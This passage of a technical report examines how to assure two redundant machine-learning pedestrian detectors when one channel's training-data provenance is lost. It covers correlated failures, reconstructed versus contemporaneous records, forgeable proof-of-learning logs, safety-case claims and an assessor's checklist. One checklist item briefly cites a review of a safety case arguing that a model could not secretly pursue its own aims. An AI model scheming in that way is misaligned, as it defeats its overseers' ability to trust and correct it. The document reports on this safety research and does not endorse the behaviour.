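With p = 0.001, this gives the earlier figure of 2.7 million encounters. Showing that the correlation is low takes almost as many encounters as the three million needed to test the whole vehicle, because both tests depend on how rarely the two detectors miss the same person. If the detectors are independent, that happens once in a million encounters.

A smaller test can still rule out a large correlation. The next table shows what the rule of three gives for tests in which the two detectors never miss the same person, if each detector's miss rate is known to be 1 in 1,000.

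| Encounters without a joint miss | Upper bound on joint misses, per million | Upper bound on ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

A hundred thousand encounters are enough to support a claim of 30 joint misses per million, which may be useful to a manufacturer willing to claim less.

In the 2022 version of the same study, Gottschalk and Rottmann calculate that testing a whole driving system directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images, even under favourable assumptions. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million. With a correlation of just 0.01, the figure would be 15 billion, or 37 billion after corrections for testing the channels separately. They estimate that the lowest correlation in their experiments would reduce the number of images by at most a factor of ten.

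Every way of getting more out of a test needs an assumption. For example, the manufacturer could test only hard pedestrians. In the example where 1% of people are hard, 1,000 encounters with them would produce about ten joint misses, enough for a rough estimate. But this requires knowing which people are hard and how common they are. Gottschalk and Rottmann do not leave out scenes that look harmless, because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have happened in situations that people would not consider critical.

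Another option is to estimate θ itself. Littlewood and colleagues considered this impractical for ordinary software because it requires many separately written versions, but a manufacturer can train 20 detectors much more easily than it can commission 20 programs. If k of the 20 miss a certain pedestrian, k(k − 1)/(20 × 19) is an unbiased estimate of θ² for that pedestrian, and its average over the test set estimates how often two such detectors would fail together. Eight misses give an estimate of 0.15. But all 20 detectors would come from one company, with its own guidelines and methods, so the result may not apply to a detector from another supplier.

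Without using labels, Gorbett and colleagues find some of the errors that two language models share. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. But if both consistently prefer the false claim, neither contradicts itself, and the method misses the error. The method therefore gives a minimum for shared error, while an argument for independence needs a maximum.

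### The remaining value of evidence about shared data

Training data still matters, because it affected the correlation more than architecture or starting weights did in the 2021 experiments. Finding that B's supplier trained on most of A's corpus would be a good reason to expect many joint failures. If the supplier used none of A's images, one cause of joint failures is removed, but the remaining correlation may be large. If two detectors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 had the EMNIST correlations, separating their data would reduce joint misses from about 710 to 580 per million. Independent failures would produce one joint miss per million, and care over the data alone could not plausibly reduce the rate that far.

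The experiments compared networks that shared all of their images with networks that shared none, but an investigator is more likely to find an overlap of 1 or 2%. The effect of such a small overlap probably depends on which images the channels share. Ten thousand pictures of empty motorway may make no measurable difference, while the 500 badly labelled images in the earlier attribution example could give both detectors the same blind spot. The investigator should look at what the shared images show and how people labelled them, then test both channels on new scenes of the same kind.

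## How reconstructed provenance compares with records made at the time

Suppose the manufacturer of the two pedestrian detectors spends six months reconstructing the provenance of channel B's training data. It searches the supplier's surviving backups, runs membership tests, compares the detectors' weights, and writes a careful report concluding that the supplier probably used none of channel A's images. The assessor then has to decide how much less to trust this report than channel A's automatic training log.

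### Advantages of a contemporaneous record

A reconstruction covers only what the investigator thought to test. Suppose B's supplier had a large public model draw the first version of every box and paid annotators to correct the results. A training pipeline that records every input would list that model, but an investigator working backwards would have to suspect its use before testing for it.

The date of a record also matters because later reconstruction is more open to bias. The engineer who set up A's logging years ago didn't know that anyone would compare A with B, and had no reason to leave anything out. Whoever reconstructs B's history knows which answer the manufacturer wants. The work involves dozens of small decisions, such as where to set a similarity threshold or whether two blurred frames show the same scene, and even an honest investigator can easily make most of them in the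 manufacturer's favor. Writing down the rules for these decisions before looking at any results removes some of this bias.

A record made at the time can also identify the model it describes. When training ends, the software computes a hash of the finished weights and stores it with the list of images. Anyone can later hash the weights in the car and check that the result matches the stored hash. Suppliers usually compress a network to fit the car's chip, however, which changes the file and therefore its hash. The record therefore needs the hashes from before and after compression, along with the conversion settings, so that somebody can repeat the compression.

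These advantages matter most for a claim that the channels share nothing, because a complete list would almost certainly include any shared image.

### Failings of contemporaneous records

Automatic records can be wrong. A script may log the configured folder while the training program loads an older copy from a cache or skips files it can't open. Records can also be too coarse. An entry such as "city_v3, 412,000 images" is useless once nobody knows what city_v3 contained. People also falsify records, either at the time or later.

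Two training-data records can both be accurate and still not show an overlap. A's log might show that the manufacturer bought footage from a video company, and B's log might show that the supplier downloaded a public research dataset. If the video company had donated some of its footage to that dataset, both detectors would have trained on the same frames. Only comparing the images would reveal this, so the manufacturer would need an overlap search even if B's complete records were found. Those records would make the search much more conclusive, because it would then cover the whole corpus.

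### Medicines and the ALCOA principles

Drug regulators have detailed rules about when records are made. MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), a post by the UK medicines regulator's inspectors, mentions high-profile cases of companies falsifying laboratory data. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) reports that the US regulator's inspectors have found more and more violations involving data.

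Both regulators use the acronym ALCOA. MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) explains the acronym to mean that data should be attributable to the person who generated them, legible and permanent, contemporaneous, original (or a certified true copy), and accurate. For a labelled photograph, that would mean knowing who drew the boxes and when, and keeping the first version as well as the corrected one.

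Many of the controls exist to stop people from rewriting records undetected. MHRA suggests books with numbered pages, because a missing page is then obvious. US rules require staff to document certain activities "at the time of performance". For electronic records, the FDA describes an audit trail, which is a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted what. If a company has sound reasons to reject a test result, it keeps the result on file with the investigation that justifies the rejection. A training record built on that principle would list the images the supplier threw out as well as those it kept.

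The rules allow limited exceptions. If an operator can't write without contaminating a sterile product, a second person may take the notes, and the operator may countersign afterwards. MHRA's *Data Integrity* (2018) allows staff to re-create a whole record only exceptionally, for instance when it is damaged beyond use. They must then either make a verified true copy or write a new version and keep the original as evidence. Both options require an original, so a reconstruction of B's training data would satisfy neither.

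MHRA also warns that data integrity controls don't necessarily guarantee data quality. A supplier could keep flawless records of boxes that it drew badly.

The analogy with medicines no longer holds when the record is gone. A drug company may still have stored samples from the batch, which a laboratory can analyse. The manufacturer can measure how well B's detector detects pedestrians, but no measurement will produce a list of the images its supplier used.

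### Aviation and requirements written after the code

Aviation authorities are more willing to accept evidence made afterwards. Under DO-178B, for many years the main standard for aircraft software, developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, write the code, and document how each step follows from the last. (The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 20-115D* accepts DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B.) Some software lacks these documents because it is open source or because a company wrote it before anyone planned to put it in an aircraft. Reverse engineering such software means working out its requirements from the code. DO-178B explicitly allows this when documents are missing or inadequate, but another clause requires developers to derive the low-level requirements from the high-level ones, which is impossible when working backwards.

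CAST-18, a June 2003 position paper from an international group of certification authorities, expressed doubts and set out what could go wrong. The paper has little authority today. According to the FAA's 2023 web page *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*, the group's papers were neither policy nor guidance, the group has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed the links to its past papers.

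The concerns are still worth knowing, and Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016), in *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, a report for the FAA, go through them together with others from their own survey and experience. Several apply almost unchanged to reconstructed provenance:

- **Copied errors.** A programmer leaves some debugging code in the product. The engineer who works out the requirements writes one for it, and a test then confirms that the code meets it. Nobody will now recognise it as a leftover.
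- **Paraphrase.** If the requirements merely restate the code in other words, tests based on them can show only that the code does what it does.
- **Gaps.** Code contains no trace of a function that somebody forgot to write. In one of the report's examples, an interface gains an amber state after programmers have written the code for red and green.
- **Missing experts.** Without someone who knows what the system is for, nobody can judge whether the recovered requirements are the right ones.
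- **Late disclosure.** Authorities may learn about the approach only after most of the work is finished.

An investigator can make the paraphrase mistake with channel B by compiling a list of sources from a surviving folder and then checking the list against the same folder. The check will pass whether or not the supplier used other data.

Rierson and Lingberg (2003), in *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects*, objected to developers who treated reverse engineering as generating paperwork. They argued that the process must establish that the documents are correct and that the software does what the system needs.

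Romanski and colleagues derive conditions from this. The developer should declare the approach in the certification plan from the start and put the code under version control before anyone writes requirements for it. Experts on the system and on the code should take part, and independent reviewers should check each level against the next. Reviewers should reject requirements that stay too close to the code, and auditors should watch the work as it happens.

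### Typical faults and two accepted projects

In a 2010 survey by the same researchers, 63 of 162 respondents had worked on a project that used reverse engineering, and only one such project was not approved. Most of the approved projects had to change their plans first. Of the certifiers who answered, 18% said they rejected any project that used reverse engineering, which is hard to reconcile with so many approvals. The researchers assume that developers eventually won approval by supplying more documents.

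They also analysed 13 completed projects with about 250,000 lines of code, for which engineers had recorded 2,064 serious problems. About 71% were errors in the code and 12% were errors in the requirements. People found 77% of the problems by reading and thinking, and the rest with tests and coverage tools. More than half came to light while engineers were working out what the code was supposed to do. This is an argument for reconstruction, because someone who has to explain every line notices things the author didn't.

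The figures need some caution because Verocel, which employed Romanski, carried out all 13 projects, and the analysis included only approved ones. The report compares Verocel's eight serious errors per thousand lines with an estimated ten for military software developed in the normal order. But Verocel received programs that already ran and that others had debugged, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

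The report's first case study is the Ada runtime, a library that programs written in the language Ada need in order to run. The FAA accepted it for the Boeing 787, including for software at the most critical level. Verocel wrote the requirements from the source code, the Ada reference manual and a description of the permitted subset of the language. AdaCore, which had developed the library, still existed and reviewed the results. Even so, Verocel could not deduce how precise the mathematical functions needed to be, because the code showed how they calculated an answer but not what accuracy was intended. When Romanski and colleagues compared the project with their own conditions, they found that the company's procedures did not formally define the role of experts, and that its review checklist did not cover whether requirements were too close to the code.

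The second project, two logic chips for a military aircraft, was meant to follow the normal order, with the customer writing the requirements and designing the chips, and Verocel checking them. The requirements were inadequate, so Verocel had to work out the detailed ones from the design. Nobody updated the certification plan, and only the final summary recorded the change. The customer's expert left partway through. The reviewers found that the chips relied on two signals arriving in a certain order, with no margin for a change in temperature or a slightly different component. The customer was reluctant to change a design that worked in the laboratory, and Verocel refused to support the audits until the customer changed it. The project still won approval, although it broke two of the conditions that the report later recommends.

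These precedents help the manufacturer less than they seem to. Engineers can read source code in full, and because it is what will run in the aircraft, they can test every requirement they recover against it. B's weights have also survived in full, but different sets of images can produce the same weights. The evidence also serves a different purpose. An aircraft authority wants to know whether the software is correct, and good documents can show that even if they were written late. The manufacturer needs to know what happened during B's training, which checking the finished detector cannot establish.

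### Nuclear plants and the Nimrod

American nuclear power had a larger version of the problem. In the 1980s, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that some utilities could not produce the calculations for their safety systems. Utilities began "design reconstitution" programmes, gathering the records that the original designers and equipment makers still held, listing what was missing and redoing the important calculations. The commission's staff reviewed the practice in NUREG-1397 (1991). In 1996, after serious problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the commission required utilities to explain in writing how they knew their plants matched their designs.

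A utility that has lost a calculation can measure the pipe and work out the load again, and the new result will be at least as good as the old one. The manufacturer can't recalculate where B's images came from, but it can list the records that no longer exist, as the nuclear industry did, and identify which of them matter for the independence claim.

Safety engineers cite the Nimrod more often than any other case when they argue against relying on evidence written afterwards. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before, more than three decades after the aircraft entered service. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) calls that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It missed the danger of fuel reaching a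 hot pipe, and BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the work into a paper exercise.

A manufacturer that has already sold thousands of cars with both detectors is under similar pressure. The comparison is limited, though, because anyone who looked could have found the Nimrod's pipe. More diligent work could have saved the aircraft, but an equally diligent investigation of channel B might find nothing because the evidence is gone.

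### Records built to be checked

An assessor can check a training record instead of taking it on trust if the supplier prepares it properly. The simplest form is a signed manifest, which lists the hashes of all training files and carries a digital signature that shows who issued it and reveals any later change. The signature doesn't prove the list's date, since the supplier can sign a new list later. To prove the date, the supplier has to make a commitment by giving a hash of the list to someone it doesn't control, such as a notary or the customer.

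The fingerprint can be very short. The supplier arranges the million image hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process with the results. After 20 rounds a single hash remains, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Changing any image changes this final hash, known as the root of a Merkle tree. The supplier can hand over the root and keep the list secret. To show later that an image was on the list, the supplier reveals the 20 neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the root, which take up 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes long.

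If it sorted the hashes before building the tree, it can also show that a file was absent by revealing the two adjacent hashes that the missing hash would fall between. This rules out only the exact file. Committing to perceptual hashes as well would let a later auditor look for near-copies.

A manifest doesn't show that the supplier trained the detector on those files and no others. For that, it needs a verifiable training log. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, describe the standard design, called proof of learning. During training, the software saves copies of the weights, together with the items used in each step and the settings. A verifier loads the saved weights θᵢ, repeats the step on the listed items xᵢ, and checks that the result is close enough to the next saved weights:

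d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here g is the training step, d is a distance between two sets of weights, and ε is a tolerance, needed because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

The verifier can check a sample of the training steps. With 100 images per step, one pass through a million images takes 10,000 steps. If the supplier had used 500 of A's images and left them out of the log, they would affect about 490 of those steps. A verifier who repeats 60 steps chosen at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one affected step, but might not notice anything wrong with it.

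### Logs produced after the fact

Kong and colleagues found that a model's owner can often produce, after training, a log that passes this check but omits an item the owner used. Broadly, this is possible because training on different ordinary images can change the weights in almost the same way, so the difference falls within the check's tolerance. The method produced valid logs for at least 98.8% of the training items in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, using only the computing resources of a university group. The results also held up against five membership tests, including LiRA.

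The researchers present this as a defence for a company accused of training on a certain photograph. The company would answer with a log showing that it could have obtained the same model without the photograph. The researchers conclude that a membership test alone can't settle such a dispute.

The result limits what a training log can prove to the manufacturer. Suppose B's supplier reappears and offers a log that contains none of A's images. If nobody outside the company has held a fingerprint of that log since training, a successful check shows only that the detector could have come from the listed images. The log may well be genuine, but the check can't distinguish it from one that the supplier fabricated recently.

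If a supplier makes a commitment at the time of training, rather than reconstructing provenance later, it has to choose what to hide before anyone asks about it. A supplier that knew from the start which images would cause trouble could still hide them. To guard against that, the customer needs its own access during training, such as an auditor who watches the data being loaded.

The method fails on items that are unlike the rest of the training data, and for linear models the researchers prove that no valid log can exist for such items. A frame of empty motorway would probably be easy to leave out of a log, but a rare scene with a wrong label might be much harder, and those are the images most likely to give two detectors the same blind spot. Each log in these experiments omitted only one item. Hiding 20,000 images at once may be more difficult, but an assessor shouldn't rely on that without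 a test.

### Data records in current standards

ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, came out in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement to publish than a full international standard. It treats a dataset as having its own life cycle, from requirements through collection and labelling to verification and maintenance, and calls for developers to document those stages.

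The aviation counterpart is ED-324/ARP6983, written by a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. It spent years in draft, so an applicant should confirm which version, if any, the authority accepts. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has published its own concept paper on machine learning, in which it expects applicants to be able to trace data from their origin through every processing step.

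Readers can easily misunderstand the word "independent" in documents such as the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance on autonomous systems (SCSC, 2022). The guidance describes verification data that people outside the development team may use for assurance. It allows those data to overlap with the developers' own, so "independent" refers to the people rather than the data. The club also cautions that its objectives are not yet "proven through use".

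These documents mainly cover the data behind one product. Two suppliers could each keep excellent records and never compare them, so a manufacturer that intends to claim independence should require the comparison in both contracts. It should also require each supplier to deposit a fingerprint of its manifest and log before delivery.

### The weight of each kind of evidence

The table rates the evidence for two channels like A and B. "No sharing" means they have no training items in common, which does not make their failures independent.

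| Evidence | Weight for showing sharing | Weight for showing no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records for both channels, committed at the time, plus an overlap search | Very strong | Strong, for the kinds of copy that the search can find |
| Complete records without a commitment, plus an overlap search | Very strong, as a supplier has little reason to invent a link | Fairly strong if backups or other traces confirm their age |
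| Records that name only the sources | Strong if both name the same source, though the suppliers may have used different parts of it | Weak, because different sources can contain the same images |
| A training log first produced after the question arose | Strong if it lists shared images | Weak, even if it passes verification |
| Both corpora without training logs, searched with planted copies | Strong for the collections, weaker for the models | Moderate, because the supplier may have trained on files it later deleted |
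| Part of one corpus | Strong for whatever the search finds | Weak, because the missing part could be entirely shared |
| Invoices, folder names and recollections | Moderate, and often the best evidence of a shared contractor | Very weak |
| Membership tests on single images | Weak, but useful for choosing what to investigate | Almost none |
| Tests on a whole dataset | Moderate if the comparison images really are comparable | Weak, unless trials on similar detectors show high power |
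| A random mark planted before release | Strong, with a known false positive rate | Weak, because the mark may not survive processing |
| A long, unusual passage reproduced by a language model | Strong | Almost none |
| Comparison of the two models' weights | Strong for a common ancestor | Moderate against a common ancestor, none against shared data |

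## Stating the result in a safety case and deciding what to do

The manufacturer must put its findings about channel B into a safety case, which explains why the vehicle is safe enough to use. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote a British military standard that calls a safety case "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the vehicle misses at most 100 pedestrians in a million". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a test report or a training log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw it as a tree, splitting the main claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one.

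A search that found no shared images supports a claim about missed pedestrians only if the supplier trained on the files that the investigator searched, the search could have found copies, and separate images lead to separate failures. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes two ways to attack such an argument. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as one of A's images turning up in B's backup. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The experiments in which networks trained on separate images still made the same mistakes are an undercutting challenge, which more searching will not resolve.

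### Three wordings of the claim

Take the earlier case in which 600,000 of B's million training images survive and an auditor has found no match among a random 3,000 of them. The manufacturer might write any of the following:

1. "Channels A and B are independent."
2. "Channels A and B have no training data in common."
3. "Of channel B's one million training images, 600,000 survive. An auditor drew 3,000 of these at random, looked for copies of the same camera frames among all of channel A's images, and found none. The search detects about 70% of cropped, recompressed or mirrored copies. With 95% confidence, at most 0.14% of the surviving images are copies of these kinds. Nobody has examined the other 400,000 images, or checked whether the channels share streets or labelling contractors."

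*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) cites an ISO definition under which a claim limits both the value of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about that value. Calling the channels "independent" limits neither. If the word means that their failures are statistically unrelated, the research on shared errors makes the claim very doubtful. "No training data in common" is more specific, but it doesn't account for the 400,000 missing images, and "data" could mean files, streets or labels.

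The evidence supports only the long version. Someone will want to shorten it for the summary page, and the sentence about the missing images is the most likely to be cut. That sentence should stay because it describes the largest gap in the evidence.

### Assurance deficits and the confidence argument

Hawkins and colleagues use "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. They recommend keeping a confidence argument separate from the safety argument, because mixing the two produces long, rambling documents in which weak points are easy to miss. For each important step in the safety argument, the confidence argument contains reasons to believe it, a list of the deficits, and a justification for tolerating those that remain. A deficit is tolerable if evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or if the safety argument doesn't depend much on the missing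 knowledge.

The 400,000 lost images don't meet the first condition, since nobody can say it's unlikely that some came from A. Whether they meet the second depends on the miss rate the manufacturer claims. If shared images raised the correlation between the two channels' errors to 0.1, the vehicle would miss about 101 pedestrians per million. That would contradict a claim of at most one per million, but not a claim of at most 110.

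*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) applies safety cases to learned components. In the data stage, one of six, developers log their decisions in collecting, processing and augmenting the data. They also explain why any reused dataset suits the new purpose, and justify each way the data fall short of their requirements. Because Channel B's log is missing, the manufacturer should record that as a deficit instead of writing a new log and filing it as the original.

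AMLAS covers one learned component at a time, so the comparison between A and B belongs in the safety case for the whole vehicle. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which developers start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck and record that choice in a model development log. Such logs for A and B would have shown whether both started from the same network.

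Paterson and colleagues also insist on keeping the final test data away from the developers. Here the missing records cause a problem that has nothing to do with redundancy. If the manufacturer tested B on images that its supplier had used for training, B's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too optimistic. The list of deficits might therefore look like this:

| Deficit | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
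| 400,000 of B's images are lost | Any of them could come from A | Include a probability of sharing in the failure estimate |
| No log links the backups to the finished detector | The supplier may have trained on files that it later deleted | Look for an image count or file list from the training run |
| Nobody knows who labelled B's images | A shared contractor could cause joint misses without any shared image | Test both channels on half-hidden people, using fresh labels |
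| B may have trained on its own test images | B's miss rate may be above 1 in 1,000 | Test B again on footage filmed after delivery |

Hawkins and colleagues also advise checking whether several lines of argument share a deficit. If the file search and the scene search used the same incomplete backup, the safety case should not present them as independent confirmations.

### The failure estimate

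The manufacturer can carry its doubt about the data into the estimate of missed pedestrians. Let s be the probability of material sharing, meaning enough shared images or labels to raise the error correlation noticeably. Write ρ₁ for the correlation if there was such sharing and ρ₀ for the correlation if there wasn't. The average correlation is then sρ₁ + (1 − s)ρ₀, and

P(both miss) = [sρ₁ + (1 − s)ρ₀] × p(1 − p) + p²

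In the earlier example, a search with 60% power started from even odds and found nothing, which left about a 30% chance that the channels share training data. If the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.1 with sharing and 0.01 without, the average correlation is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.037. If each channel misses a pedestrian with probability p = 0.001, both miss about 38 pedestrians per million, compared with one per million if they failed independently.

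Only p comes directly from tests. The 30% depends on how likely sharing seemed before the search, and both correlations are guesses. The safety case should say so and show what happens when they change:

| Chance of sharing | ρ with sharing | ρ without sharing | Both miss, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 38 |
| 0% | not applicable | 0.01 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 56 |
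| 30% | 0.3 | 0.01 | 98 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 619 |

Even if the manufacturer were certain that the channels share nothing, the estimate would fall only from 38 to 11. The last row uses the correlations from the handwritten-letter experiment. If the detectors resembled the networks in that experiment, ruling out sharing would lower the figure from 619 to about 580, and the manufacturer would have spent six months investigating a minor part of the problem.

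The figure of 38 is also an average of two very different possibilities. Under the assumptions in the first row, the true rate has a 70% chance of being 11 and a 30% chance of being 101. Every car has the same two detectors, so if the rate is 101, it is 101 for the whole fleet. An assessor with a limit of 50 per million should not accept the design just because the average is 38.

The argument behind the estimate could also be wrong in a way nobody has thought of. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that this is true of any assessment made before a system enters service, and mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) recommends a "backup" claim, a weaker bound that the manufacturer can hold with more confidence. Here the bound can be detector A's own miss rate of 1,000 per million, because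 the two detectors can't both miss a pedestrian more often than A alone does. If the manufacturer is 90% confident in its estimate and uses this bound for the remaining 10%, the cautious figure is 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 134 per million, 100 of which comes from the doubt about the argument.

Several published methods calculate confidence in a whole safety case from ratings of its parts. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that applying one of three such methods to a case with about 350 elements takes 13 to 26 hours, assuming five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence. That is a manageable amount of work, but the results may not be very trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined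 twelve proposals for NASA and found examples where nine of them gave implausible answers. They want more validation before anyone relies on such methods to approve a critical system. The formula above is crude, but an assessor can see and change every guess in it.

### Five options

Hawkins and colleagues list four responses to a deficit: change the design, restrict the system's use, change the argument, or collect more evidence. These give the manufacturer five practical options.

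The manufacturer could **accept the pair with an allowance for common causes**, which serves the same purpose as the beta factor for hardware. This is reasonable if the vehicle meets its target even with pessimistic inputs. For example, if the target is 200 joint misses per million, the manufacturer could assume a correlation of 0.1 throughout and claim about 101 per million. It would not need to settle whether the supplier used A's images, but it would need evidence that the correlation is no higher than 0.1.

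**Retraining one channel on recorded data** makes sense if the lost records are the main remaining doubt. Under the assumptions in the first row, it would bring the estimate down to 11, but not to one. Retraining can also create new links between the channels. If the manufacturer retrains B itself, both channels may end up with the same labelling guidelines, contractor or pretrained network.

**Changing the sensor or the method.** If the target is close to one per million, two camera detectors trained for the same task are unlikely to meet it, however good their records. AMLAS allows for lighter assurance of a learned component when one that does not use machine learning provides redundancy. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer to guard learned components with simpler, conventionally engineered ones, but concede that this is difficult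 when the guard itself needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* suggests detecting all obstacles, human or not. A channel built that way could work without pedestrian labels, so it would not learn from photographs in which annotators had overlooked someone.

**The manufacturer could limit the vehicle's use** to motorways, where it meets far fewer pedestrians. If it met a hundredth as many per kilometre as in town, a miss rate of 38 per million would cause as many missed people per kilometre as a rate of 0.38 per million in town. However, someone walking on a motorway at night beside a broken-down car may be much harder to detect than the average pedestrian, so the manufacturer would have to measure the miss rate again for motorways. Hawkins also recommends considering temporary limits, or even stopping operation,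 while engineers assess a new challenge to a safety case.

The manufacturer can **drop the credit for redundancy**, keeping B in the car but claiming only what A achieves alone, 1,000 misses per million. This is the right choice if the manufacturer can't defend any estimate of the correlation, and a sensible default until the investigation ends. The manufacturer may then have to show that other parts of the vehicle reduce the risk enough.

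### The cost of reconstruction and of retraining

Retraining B may take less computing time than running a likelihood-ratio membership test on it. The test can need a hundred or more reference detectors, and training each takes about as much computing as retraining B once. The larger burdens of retraining are collecting and labelling new images, testing the new detector on at least 3,000 pedestrians, and getting it approved again. A manufacturer with well-documented footage from another vehicle programme can avoid much of the collecting and labelling.

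Reconstruction may also fail to settle anything, and then the manufacturer has to pay for both. Let R be the cost of reconstruction, T the cost of retraining, and c the chance that reconstruction makes retraining unnecessary. Reconstructing first costs R + (1 − c)T on average, so it saves money only if

R < cT

If reconstruction has a 20% chance of success, it saves money on average only if it costs less than a fifth as much as retraining. Comparing file hashes or checking B's weights against public networks takes days and easily meets that condition. A six-month investigation of a corpus that is 40% missing probably doesn't. The investigation may still be worth doing, because the manufacturer can't learn about the risk in the cars it has already sold by retraining.

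A joint test on 100,000 new pedestrian encounters could be a better use of the money. With a correlation of 0.1, both channels would miss the same ten or so pedestrians, and with 0.01 only about one. The test would usually distinguish the two cases, whatever caused the correlation. The test images would again need to be labelled under a stricter guideline than the training images.

### The assessor's checklist

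Hawkins lists three common faults in safety cases: looking only for favourable evidence, starting after the design is finished, and treating the case as paperwork. A reconstruction always starts late, and the manufacturer is paying for it, so the assessor should check for signs that the investigators worked towards a particular answer.

- **Thresholds chosen after the results.** Ask for a dated plan. If there is none, rerun the search with a looser threshold and inspect the extra matches.
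- **Unreported methods.** Ask for the computer logs as well as the report. Suppose the channels do share data, and an investigator runs five independent tests that each have 60% power. The chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, so an investigator who reports only the most convenient test can nearly always report a negative result.
- **No planted copies.** Without them, "no matches" may mean only that the software was not working.
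- **A convenient unit.** A report that counts identical files but leaves out scenes and labelling contractors may have dropped them because of what they showed.
- **A shrinking denominator.** "None of the images examined" should come with the number that nobody examined.
- **Discarded matches.** Ask for every match that the investigators rejected, with the reason, and check some without looking at the reason first.
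- **Labels in place of evidence.** *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The evidence for one premise carried the label "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph of assertion.
- **No recorded challenges.** A case that lists no objections probably means that nobody looked for any.

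Those reviewers also wrote counter-cases, structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. An assessor could ask someone outside the project to argue, from the same files, that B's supplier did use A's images. The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. If that is too much work, a second team can repeat only the search, using thresholds fixed in advance and planted copies that the first team has never seen.
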